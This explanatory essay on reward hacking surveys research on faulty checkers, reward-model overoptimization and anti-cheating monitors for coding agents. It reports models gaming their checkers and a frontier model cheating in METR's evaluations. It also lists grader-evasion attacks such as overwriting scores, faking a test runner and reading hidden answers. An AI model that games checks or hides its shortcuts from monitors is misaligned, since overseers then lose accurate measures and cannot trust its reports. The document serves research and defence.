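Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when a search raises a *proxy* score, such as a checker's, while the score on the true objective falls, as with the boat that circled for points instead of racing.

In their example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the checker checks only the attic, cleaning only that room scores 1, while cleaning only the other two scores 0 despite doing twice as much good. A search that follows the score would therefore move from the better behaviour to the worse one.

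If the robot either always or never cleans a given room, a checker that looks at both the attic and the bedroom never gives a higher score to a lower true value. But it can if the robot can also clean a room on only some days. For example, cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic every other day has a true value of 1.5 and a score of 0.5. Cleaning only the attic, every day, has a true value of 1 and a score of 1, so the checker ranks the two in the wrong order.

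Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can mix its behaviours at random in any proportion, a score that varies between behaviours is safe from hacking only if it ranks them exactly as the true objective does. Otherwise, some change in behaviour raises the score but does worse on the true objective, though the proof doesn't show that a particular search will find that change.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the scoring rule rewards the wrong thing. In the second, the rule may be reasonable, but the environment lets the system bypass the task. A survey by Gupta and Joshi describes an extreme case of the second kind, where a small model could overwrite the program that scored it. The model's hack rate reached 99.9%, and only 1.2% of its answers were right.

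### How a rare shortcut takes over

Suppose a model has two strategies. The honest one passes the check half the time, and its answers are always right when they pass. The shortcut always passes but is never right. At first, the model uses the honest strategy for 99% of its answers and the shortcut for 1%.

In a simple model of training, each update multiplies every strategy's share by *e* to the power of its pass rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. Before rescaling, the honest strategy's share is multiplied by about 1.65 and the shortcut's by about 2.72.

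| Updates | Shortcut's share | Checker's score | True success | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.51 | 0.50 | 2% |
| 5 | 11% | 0.55 | 0.45 | 20% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 75% |
| 15 | 95% | 0.97 | 0.03 | 97% |

Someone who watches only the score sees steady progress. In this example, the last column also equals *f*, the share of wrong answers that pass. Reading ten randomly chosen passing answers before training would miss the shortcut about 82% of the time. Reading ten after the tenth update would almost certainly reveal it.

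The shortcut spreads faster on harder tasks because honest answers pass less often. If the honest strategy passes 90% of the time, the shortcut takes 46 updates to make up half of all answers. At a 50% pass rate it takes 10, and at 10% it takes 6. Hard tasks are often the ones people most want automated search for.

A rarer shortcut takes longer to spread, but not in proportion to its rarity. A shortcut that starts in one answer in a million makes up more than half of the answers after 28 updates, compared with 10 for one that starts in one answer in a hundred. But the model has to produce the shortcut before training can reinforce it. DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote 512 answers per training step, so a one-in-a-million answer would have appeared about once every 2,000 steps.

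The example doesn't account for the fact that the honest strategy can improve. If the model learned to solve every problem honestly before the shortcut spread, the shortcut would no longer have an advantage.

### Random errors and errors a model can learn to trigger

The shortcut works because the checker makes the same mistake every time. If the errors were random, no strategy could exploit them. Right answers would average a score of *a* and wrong ones *f*, a difference of *a* − *f* in favor of right answers. Training would still favor right answers, but more weakly than with an error-free checker.

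The language-model checker in an earlier table had an *a* of 0.838 and an *f* of 0.336. If its errors were random, training with it would keep about half the signal of a perfect checker. But it is nearly useless for finding rare right answers, because that depends on the ratio *a*/*f*, which is only about 2.5.

Experiments with random errors mostly support this. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when they reversed the rewards on 30% of the questions.

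In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with errors that a model can learn to trigger or avoid. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can compute, and added one deliberate fault at a time to an exact checker. Gupta and Joshi report that the model ended up getting 85.6% of the sums right with the exact checker.

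| Fault | Effect on true success |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Slower learning, similar final result |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | Slower learning, similar final result |
| Passes answers that are close to right | Stops improving too early |
| Passes any answer with a certain polite word | Stops improving at 64.3% |
| Passes any answer that names a certain programming language | Falls to 0.6% |

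The last two faults look alike, but each word led the model into a different habit. It could put the polite word in front of an ordinary calculation. To use the other word, it wrote something that looked like a program and then made up the output. Training rewarded this so reliably that the model stopped doing the calculations.

The false-pass rate at the start did not predict the damage. The collapse began from a very low rate, and in another comparison, a checker with more errors did less harm than one with fewer. When the checker passed answers that were close to right, its false-pass rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps. Gupta and Joshi report that the damage tracked how often the model used the trigger at the start multiplied by how much the trigger raised its score. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. Similarly, a shortcut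 that passed half the time in the worked example would have no advantage over the honest strategy.

False rejections did less harm here because the model could switch from the format that the checker rejected to one that it accepted, whereas false passes let a model earn the full reward with wrong answers. But if the checker rejects every right answer to a problem, as when tests require a function name that the issue never mentions, the model cannot learn to solve that problem legitimately. Even milder false rejections can reduce accuracy; in another study in the survey, repairing them raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%.

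Checkers with unplanned faults can cause the same kind of collapse. Gupta and Joshi describe a model whose outputs almost all became one stock phrase that an AI judge accepted. With a different judge, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

Weak tests do not always lead to this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied naturally occurring false passes in tests for short programs. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, these false passes inflated the training score by 8.37 points, while accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed. Perhaps the gaps in the tests differed from problem to problem, so no single habit exploited many of them. Gupta and Joshi suspect that audits of a fixed set of answers understate how often a model in training will find exploitable false passes, but they note that nobody has measured this directly.

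### A checker that reads only the end of the answer

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace six digits according to a table of rules, which gave a 12-digit answer. The checker compared only the last two digits. Every question came with a hint that had the right last two digits and at least one mistake before them, so copying the hint gave a wrong answer that passed.

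The researchers first showed the model examples of right answers, answers copied from a hint, and answers that fail. They then trained it against the checker for 20 rounds, with 320 answers in total. On new questions, the pass rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of right answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The pass rate rose and the share of right answers fell in all five runs, and in five more that started from a different mix of examples. The hint made the exploit very easy to find, and wrong answers already made up 56% of the passes when training began.

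To see how much the starting point matters, Moya and colleagues varied it in a simpler simulation, where two thirds of answers passed at first:

| Share of passes wrong at the start | What happened to the share of right answers |
|---|---|
| 10% | Rose throughout |
| 30% | Rose, then fell |
| 50% | Fell throughout |

This result is less alarming than the worked example, where the true success rate falls from the first update even though only 2% of passes are wrong. In the simulation, training also turned failed answers into right ones, and at 10% this gain outweighed the increase in wrong passes.

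The result depended on the features of the failed answers as well as on the starting share of passing answers that were wrong. The researchers kept that share at 30% and changed only the features of the failed answers. The share of right answers rose throughout in one version and began to fall early in another. All the answers depend on the same parameters, so an update that moves the model away from failed answers can also move it towards right answers or towards wrong ones that pass.

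Moya and colleagues also prove that, in general, no program can detect hacking from the training log alone. Two tasks can have the same questions and the same checker, even though every answer that passes is right in one and some are wrong in the other. The checker gives the same scores in both, so the model gets the same updates and every number in the log is the same. Someone who knows more about the task may be able to detect the hacking, for example by reading some of the answers that passed.

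### Seven faulty checkers and an exact one

In most real tasks, nobody knows the true score of every answer, so researchers can't watch hacking develop. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can calculate the true score. Access rules allow or block an action according to ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features mattered to each decision. The model had to explain decisions by naming those features and no others.

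Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each of seven kinds of faulty checker. An exact checker scored every answer but did not affect the training. The model's true score was 0.731 at the start. Where the table has two values, they come from two runs.

| Checker used for training | True score at the end |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Asks only whether the named features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
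| Rewards naming the right features, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 |
| Uses rules with one missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Confuses some similar features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses a language model to read the explanation | 0.865 |

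An explanation could pass the checkers in the second and third rows by naming too many features. In the first of the two runs in the second row, the checker's final score was 0.940, but the true score had fallen to 0.667. One late explanation named eight features when only three mattered.

The checker that tested only the decision passed nearly every answer, so in 137 of the 150 steps the model had no difference in score to learn from.

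Frequent random errors harmed the model about as much as padding did. But a 15% chance of misreading each of ten features affects about 80% of explanations, so Arunkumar and colleagues measured the damage relative to how often each checker ranked a worse explanation above a better one. By this measure, checkers that scored too generously did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too harshly.

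They repeated the experiment with other software and another model. The generous check in the second row again did harm in all ten runs, clearly in seven. But the loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. Generous checkers again did more damage for the same amount of misranking, by a factor of 3.2, but the margin of error is 1.0 to 10.5. They also cite a study of school mathematics problems in which random false rejections did more harm than random false passes. So the evidence that false passes are worse is strongest for errors that a model can learn to trigger.

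The researchers ran each checker on prepared explanations before any training, and its ranking errors helped predict which kind of failure would follow. This seems to contradict the finding by Egashira and colleagues that early error rates predict little. But the researchers had already thought of padding as an exploit, and the prepared set included padded explanations. Without them, the same checker could have looked safe.

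### The same effect with learned reward models

Developers knew of this problem before they trained models mainly with automatic checkers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it for reward models, which estimate what people would prefer. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its choices, then searched for answers that a smaller one scored highly. As the search went on, the large model's scores for those answers rose at first and then fell.

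This happened in training and also when a finished model wrote *n* answers and the small reward model picked one. For the second method, the results fit a simple formula:

true score = d × (α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers are from the model's usual ones, and *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. If, for illustration, *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.25, the formula gives:

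| Answers to choose from | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, 60,000 answers give a worse result than ten. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data with up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed it with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. A larger language model exploited the reward model's errors no more than a smaller one did. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no equally clear law for the amount of training data, and that later work found the same rise and fall in training methods that use no separate reward model.

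Simple random error can't explain the fall. Suppose each score is an answer's true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. If an answer scores 2 points above average, then on average 1 point comes from higher quality and 1 point from error. The score exaggerates the improvement, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. For true quality to fall, the reward model must make some other kind of error, such as overrating a certain style.

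### Cheating in tests of a frontier model

The experiments so far used small models or faults that researchers had built in. METR (2026) reports a related problem in its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was estimating the model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same agent software. It counts as cheating any gain from bugs in the test environment or from methods that the task forbids. In some cases, for example, the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts:

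| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, for the same model on the same tasks. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks. Cheating that METR failed to detect counts as success even in the lowest estimate.

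METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of what the model can do. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors on software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

The evaluation does not show whether training taught the model to cheat. METR notes that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats. METR is somewhat reassured that the cheating was easy to see, because more dangerous behaviour might then be visible too. It could be more worried by a later model that appeared to cheat much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

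### When the habit spreads to other tasks

A model can keep a habit it learned from a faulty checker when it does work that the checker never scored. Arunkumar and colleagues took a model that had learned to pad its explanations and tested it on real access rules it had not seen in training. It still named nearly every feature, including many that did not matter. But it scored highest overall of the models they compared, because naming almost everything happened to score well on these rules. A held-out test can therefore miss a bad habit if the test has the same weakness as the original checker.

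Learned hacking may also spread to more serious behaviour. Moya and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, from November 2025, and an earlier study of models that tamper with their own rewards. They take these as evidence that learned hacking can lead to such tampering or to broader *misalignment*, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended. If so, reading the answers to the training tasks is not enough to find all the damage, because some of it may appear only on other tasks.

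## Keeping a checker reliable during a search

A checker that works on ordinary candidates can still fail on the ones a search finds, so a team has to look for faults before, during and after the search. *The Verification Horizon*, published in June 2026, describes how Alibaba's Qwen team does this when it trains coding agents.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) judges checkers by three qualities. A *scalable* checker can score candidates cheaply in the numbers that training needs. A *faithful* one measures what the user wanted and not just a narrow part of it. A *robust* one stays accurate on unusual candidates, including those from a model that is learning to exploit it. Each common type of checker falls short on one of these:

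| Checker | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Yes | Only in part | Fairly |
| Language model as judge | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expert review | No | Yes | Yes |

The last row overstates how reliable experts are, since the maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had already merged.

### Test the checker on known solutions

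The easiest way to test a checker is to run it on one solution known to be right and one known to be wrong. The Qwen team builds its tasks from GitHub pull requests, as SWE-bench does, and requires each task's tests to fail on the code from before the fix and pass on the code from after it. If they don't, an AI agent repairs the tests. This takes two test runs per task and no human reading, but it only shows that the tests can distinguish those two versions. The wrong `page_count` function that rounded to the nearest page would still pass.

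A better test includes many kinds of wrong solution. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks on a simulated smartphone, where an agent might send messages, book a cab or edit a calendar. Its checker compares every action that changes something against a list of required actions. Details such as an email's ID must match exactly, while a language model compares free text.

The researchers first altered the correct actions in ways that should or should not change the verdict, and looked at whether the checker agreed. A team can rerun such tests in minutes, but they cover only the mistakes that someone thought of. The researchers therefore also labelled 450 real runs by hand. They compared the full checker with a language model that got all the same criteria and judged each run by itself:

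| Checker | Agreement with people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |
| Full checker | 98% | 99% | 95% |

*Recall*, which earlier sections called *a*, is the share of correct candidates that pass. The rounded figures imply that about 310 of the 450 runs were failures. The language model alone passed about 100 of these failures, while the full checker, which used the same model, passed one or two. Labelling 450 runs at ten minutes each would take 75 hours.

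### Remove tasks whose instructions and tests disagree

Tests can run without errors and still check something the instruction never asked for. In one task that the Qwen team found, the whole instruction was "do-while loop", but the tests also covered an unrelated operator. Another instruction referred the reader to a private Slack channel. In a third task, the tests required an output message with a typo.

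The team built an AI judge to find such tasks. The judge gets the instruction, the tests and a working copy of the project where it can run commands. It decides whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match it. Several runs vote on each task, and the team compared the votes with human labels. In this table, the candidates are the tasks, and a task passes if the judge accepts it.

| Judge (three votes) | Clear instruction: precision / recall | Matching tests: precision / recall |
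|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | 95.5% / 92.2% | 73.5% / 76.6% |
| With worked examples | 100% / 85.7% | 78.7% / 78.7% |
| With examples and the official fix | 100% / 83.1% | 75.9% / 87.2% |

Matching is harder to judge because it requires working out from the code what the tests cover. Even when the judge could consult the official fix, about a quarter of the tasks it accepted had tests that didn't match. Based on the percentages, the sample seems to have contained only 47 tasks with matching tests, so the versions differ by just a few tasks.

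The last version takes 27 turns per vote on average. Judging 10,000 tasks with three votes each would take about 810,000 turns, but a team does this work once per task, not once per candidate. A model trained on the filtered tasks did better on two SWE-bench variants and about the same on SWE-bench Verified. The judge also found far more bad tasks among those that a model had never solved, so a team that sets such tasks aside as "hard" may be collecting broken ones.

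It is also possible to avoid many mismatches when writing the tasks. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, present 69 software projects in which an agent builds on its own code through 5 to 15 steps. They followed four rules:

- Take the instruction and the tests from the same existing source, such as the specification of a programming language.
- Test the program only from outside, for example through its command line, so that any internal design can pass.
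- Give the agent some public tests to confirm that it has understood the task, but grade it with hidden ones.
- Have experienced engineers review the design first, and later compare the finished instruction with the tests.

The third rule exposed an error in an agent's web-page layout program, which passed every public test but got the size of some elements wrong. Only 2 of the public tests covered this kind of layout, compared with 22 of the hidden ones. The fourth rule is expensive because it requires two rounds of review by engineers with at least five years' experience. The first rule works only where a suitable source exists, and a new product often has none.

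### Keep the grader out of the candidate's reach

To grade a program, the checker has to run code that the agent wrote. Zeng and colleagues treat this code as hostile, much as Comparator does with Lean proofs. They rebuild the program from its source, run it in a separate container, and deny it permission to read the expected answers or write the score. They also stop all the agent's processes before calculating the score. If fewer tests run than expected, the step scores zero.

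The researchers then attacked their own checkers. These attacks worked at first:

| Attack | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A background process overwrites the score | Passed | The score goes through a channel that the agent can't write to |
| A fake test runner reports that every test passed | Passed | The grader's own test runner loads first |
| The program reads the expected answers from disk | Passed 62 of 133 tests | Only the administrator account can read the answers |
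| The program stores its outputs and reuses them | 194 times faster, against 38 times for the reference solution | The inputs change slightly on every timed call |

After each repair, they retried the attack and reran the reference solutions, because a repair that blocks cheating can also block legitimate solutions. This work mainly takes time from people who are good at thinking of attacks. Isolation was also incomplete in 13 of the 69 projects, because the agent had access to the public internet, where it might find code to copy.

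### Review how the agent got its results

A grader that looks only at the final code can't tell whether an agent fixed a bug or copied the official fix. The Qwen team had already removed later changes from each project's history and cut off the internet where the task didn't need it. It then used an automated review to look for seven suspicious behaviours. *The Verification Horizon* reports how often runs with each behaviour passed the tests, compared with 60.0% of all runs:

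| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching the official fix | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Searching outside sources for the fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Writing code with the grader in mind | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Changing tests or expected outputs | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Changing the test settings or environment | 8.3% | 41.5% |

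Only the first two had above-average pass rates. The team suggests that its precautions made the other five less rewarding. But agents may also try them more often when a task is hard, which alone would lower the pass rate.

A behaviour with a low pass rate can still produce many doubtful passes. Runs that fitted the code to visible tests made up about a quarter of all passes, five times as many as runs that fetched the official fix. A team that investigated only behaviours with high pass rates would miss most of the doubtful results.

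The team next added a monitor to training. It checks the record of each run, including the commands, the internet access and the files the agent opened. If it finds a pattern on its list, such as opening the original pull request, the training program lowers the reward. An AI reviewer regularly reads a sample of runs, mostly ones that passed or set off the monitor, and updates the list with any new trick that keeps recurring.

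In the results, a *hacked* pass is one that set off the monitor and a *clean* pass is one that did not:

| Benchmark | Clean passes, without → with monitor | Hacked passes, without → with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% → 64.98% | 41.35% → 0.70% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% → 66.33% | 23.76% → 0.84% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% → 50.27% | 20.61% → 0.13% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% |

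With the two kinds added together, the average pass rate fell from 68.79% to 61.09%. Someone who looked only at the test results would have chosen the model trained without the monitor, even though about 42% of that model's passes were hacked.

These are the developer's own measurements. The paper's introduction credits the improvement to the task judge and the monitor together, but the published comparison only adds or removes the monitor. The same monitor also determines which passes count as clean, so a pass that used a shortcut missing from its list would not be penalized in training and would count as clean in the results. Having someone outside the project read a random sample of the clean passes would be a fairer test.

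Monitoring requires storing and searching the full record of every run, and it can penalise honest work. For example, one agent that the team lists as changing the tests had added a new test file, possibly just to reproduce the bug. Training a model against a monitor may also teach it to hide its shortcuts instead of giving them up.

### Score samples with checks that the search never uses

Once a monitor affects the reward, it is part of what the model learns to satisfy, so a team needs some other check to find out whether the gains are real. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of checkers for robots, propose using a panel of checkers that the model has never trained against. Each time the team saves a version of the model, it gives the panel some results that the training checker passed and counts how many the panel rejects. The survey also proposes a ratio:

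confirmed share of the gain = gain in panel score / gain in training score

If the training score rises from 50% to 80% and the panel's score from 48% to 57%, the ratio is 9/30, or 0.3. A ratio of 1 means the panel's score rose as much as the training score. A negative ratio means the panel's score fell while the training score rose. In the experiment by Moya and colleagues, where the checker read only the last two digits, the pass rate rose by 29.9 points while the share of right answers fell by 28.3. With an exact checker as the panel, the ratio would have been −0.95.

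Wan and colleagues have not tried the method, and they warn that the ratio is unstable when the training gain is small. The panel can also share the training checker's weakness, as happened with the model that padded its explanations and still did well on new access rules. I would therefore choose checks that work in different ways, such as hidden tests, a judge from another company and a person who reads ten results.

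An agent's own report is a poor substitute for hidden tests. In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, agents often declared a step complete and mentioned no problems. Of those steps, 57% failed the hidden tests, not much less than the 65% of all steps that failed.

Running a panel takes fairly little compute. Three checkers that each score 300 results for 20 saved versions make 18,000 checks, compared with the 5.3 million answers in R1-Zero's training. Building three good checkers takes more work. They also become less reliable with use, because a team that keeps adjusting its training until the panel's score rises is optimizing against the panel too. The team then needs a separate, unused check for the final result.

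### Stop when the two scores separate

In the Qwen team's training run without the monitor, the test score could stay high or rise while the share of clean passes fell sharply towards the end. A team that sees this should stop the run and go back to the version it saved before the held-out score began to fall.

Some drops in the held-out score are due to chance. With 300 results, a score near 50% has a margin of about 6 points either way, so a two-point drop is no reason to stop. A better approach is to set a rule before the run starts, such as stopping when two saved versions in a row score more than 6 points below the best one. If the held-out score stays level while the training score keeps rising, the extra training is probably wasting computing power and may be reinforcing unwanted behavior.

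A team that stops loses whatever training it did after the last good version. Frequent checks reduce this loss, and in some cases they are essential. In one experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the false-pass rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps, so a team that checked every 100 steps could have missed the whole change.

### Repair the checker and rescore old results

When Froger and colleagues used their checker to train an agent, the agent learned to exploit an early version of it. In the search tasks, the agent only has to send the user an answer, so the verdict depended heavily on the language model that compared free text. The agent filled its messages with increasingly complicated code that contained no useful information, and the language model accepted them. The researchers then added a check of each message's style, the same for every task, which stopped the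 exploit in later experiments.

Sometimes it is better to change what the checker looks at. *The Verification Horizon* describes AI judges that scored web pages from screenshots, in some cases with the code as well. The model learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. The team replaced these judges with one that clicks through the page in a browser and scores what happens. Code length then stayed stable, and the model did better on new tasks. To save computing power, the new judge plans all its clicks in advance instead of choosing each one after seeing the last result.

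A repair can also make a checker worse. The Qwen team repeatedly rewrote the instructions for an AI evaluator of complete programs, which had sometimes judged code without running it, fixed bugs before grading or made excuses for failed tests. The evaluator picked the best of up to four programs, as judged by the original projects' tests, 57.9% of the time with the first revision and 67.4% with the fourth. The fifth revision added long lists of forbidden commands, and the figure fell to 59.6%. With only 104 tasks, part of that fall could be chance, but the extra rules did not help. After any repair, a team should rerun the checker on the known good and bad solutions, with the new exploit added to the bad ones.

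After repairing the checker, the team has to rescore its old candidates, including the rejected ones, because the repair can turn passes into failures and failures into passes. If the search used a model that was no longer being trained and the team kept the candidates, rescoring takes only computing time. If a model has trained on false passes, the team has to return to a version from before the exploit appeared and repeat the training.

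### Whether every checker has to keep changing

The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, so checkers have to change too. Its experiments are consistent with this but do not test it directly. The monitor's list of patterns changed during training, but the published comparison has no run with a fixed list. All the checkers in the paper, which are tests, AI judges, AI evaluators and user feedback, also approximate what users want.

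The claim is too broad because it doesn't hold for exact checkers. The rules of Go determined the winners of AlphaGo Zero's first random games as accurately as those of its best games. Similarly, a more capable model can find more proofs that a correct kernel accepts, but no model can find a valid proof of a false statement.

The paper also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program does what its specification requires. This limit doesn't rule out a reliable proof kernel, because a kernel only checks the proof that comes with a program. It can avoid false passes completely if it is allowed to reject some correct programs, such as those that come without a proof.

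People still have to maintain other things around a kernel:

- **The kernel's code.** Developers have to fix bugs like those that AI models found in 2026, even though the rules of logic stay the same.
- **The statements.** Wan and colleagues point out that formal checkers give strong guarantees only where their criteria represent the task, which the faulty statements in Formal Conjectures did not.
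- **The problems.** Once a model proves every theorem in its training set, it needs harder ones to keep learning, but the kernel can stay as it is.

Teams that use a proof kernel can therefore put most of their effort into getting the statements right, but those that rely on ordinary tests or an AI judge should plan for repairs to the checker each time they train a stronger model.

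## Dividing review between people and AI systems

Repairing checkers and reading samples take people's time, and a company that doubles its output with AI rarely doubles its staff. Software companies faced this problem before most others, and their code-hosting systems record who reviewed what.

### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests they merged per month within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company's labels marked about 90% of these pull requests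 as written by AI.

The 2.09 figure covers the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, and it includes changes that would have happened without AI. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same months, their main estimate of AI's effect was an increase of 1.46 times. That estimate is also uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

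The total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company made up the difference mostly with AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

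These percentages don't show how much the volume of pull requests grew. For every 100 in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. If the earlier percentages applied in early 2025, the number that a person commented on rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They drew about 9% more comments but no more rounds of revision, so the delay doesn't seem to come from authors redoing the work.

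### What a flat revert rate shows

As AI use grew at this company, *reverts* (changes that undo earlier ones) became a slightly smaller share of all changes, and the merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%. If lighter review had let through many changes that broke things immediately, reverts should have risen sharply. He et al. take these figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair.

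The revert rate is a much weaker measure of smaller or slower damage, partly because it falls when changes grow faster than reverts. The researchers estimate that AI use led each developer to open 1.4 times as many reverts and 1.8 times as many changes overall. Suppose a team goes from 20 reverts in 1,000 changes to 28 in 1,800. Its revert rate falls from 2% to about 1.6%, even though eight more changes were bad enough for someone to undo. The rate also doesn't link each revert to the change it undoes, so it can't show whether AI-written code failed more often than human-written code.

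Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than changes overall. Without records of the bugs, the researchers can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code. Developers followed their AI-written changes with bug fixes no more often than with new features. This is only weak evidence that the faults were old, because the data don't show which files each change touched.

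Before anyone can revert a faulty change, someone has to notice the fault and trace it to the change, and people who read less code may notice fewer faults. Many problems never lead to a revert. For example, METR's maintainers rejected some changes for ignoring a project's conventions. Ignoring conventions makes later work harder but doesn't break anything immediately.

A different weakness of merge rates is that more lenient review raises them. They can also make AI review look worse than it is. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' pull requests in open-source projects. Those with comments only from AI reviewers merged 45% of the time, compared with 68% for those with comments only from people. But a pull request may have no human comments because no maintainer cared about it. The paper also found that in 60% of the abandoned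 pull requests with only AI review, at most 30% of the comments raised a serious problem. It did not count this for the merged pull requests, so the comments there may have been just as poor.

### How reviewers spend their time

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analysed open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output grew by 183%. The share of changes reviewed by another person stayed near 80% where the researchers detected no AI use. It was typically about 8 percentage points lower where they did, but the gap disappeared when they weighted the figures by contributor.

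The share of changes that people reviewed fell clearly only for 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk with automation tools. For these accounts, it fell from about half in early 2024 to less than 30% later, or to about 40% when counting only projects that were active throughout.

Human comments per line fell much more widely. By June 2026, they were at 36% of their early 2024 level for changes with detected AI use and 46% for the rest. Since the median contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code, the total number of comments on each contributor's work probably stayed about the same or rose slightly. The pattern was the same at the company that He and colleagues studied, where the median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. In both cases, people seem to have spread a similar amount of close attention over far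 more code.

This need not be a loss if AI tools remove the small errors that reviewers used to point out. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Among those who answered the question, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level matters like design and intent. Interviewees said AI made this possible by catching small errors, but also that they had too much code to read closely. In the survey, 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed a change less thoroughly than they wanted to.

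AI review was already common at this company, where 82% of all respondents had used it themselves. Most of those who answered questions about its effects thought it made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). But none of the study's four measures of AI review was associated with less difficulty keeping up, and people who had used AI to review reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't.

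This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI review alone solves the problem. It doesn't show that AI review is useless, because the people with the most to review may be the most likely to try it, as some of the interviews suggest. More than three times as many respondents agreed as disagreed that keeping up was difficult, but only about 9% of the people invited took part, and those who were struggling may have been more willing to answer.

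The remedies that respondents most often chose as helpful were a self-review before submission (27%) and a clearer explanation of the change's purpose (26%), both of which move work back to the author. Newman and colleagues asked for opinions and did not measure whether either remedy saves time.

### Testing whether anyone understands the work

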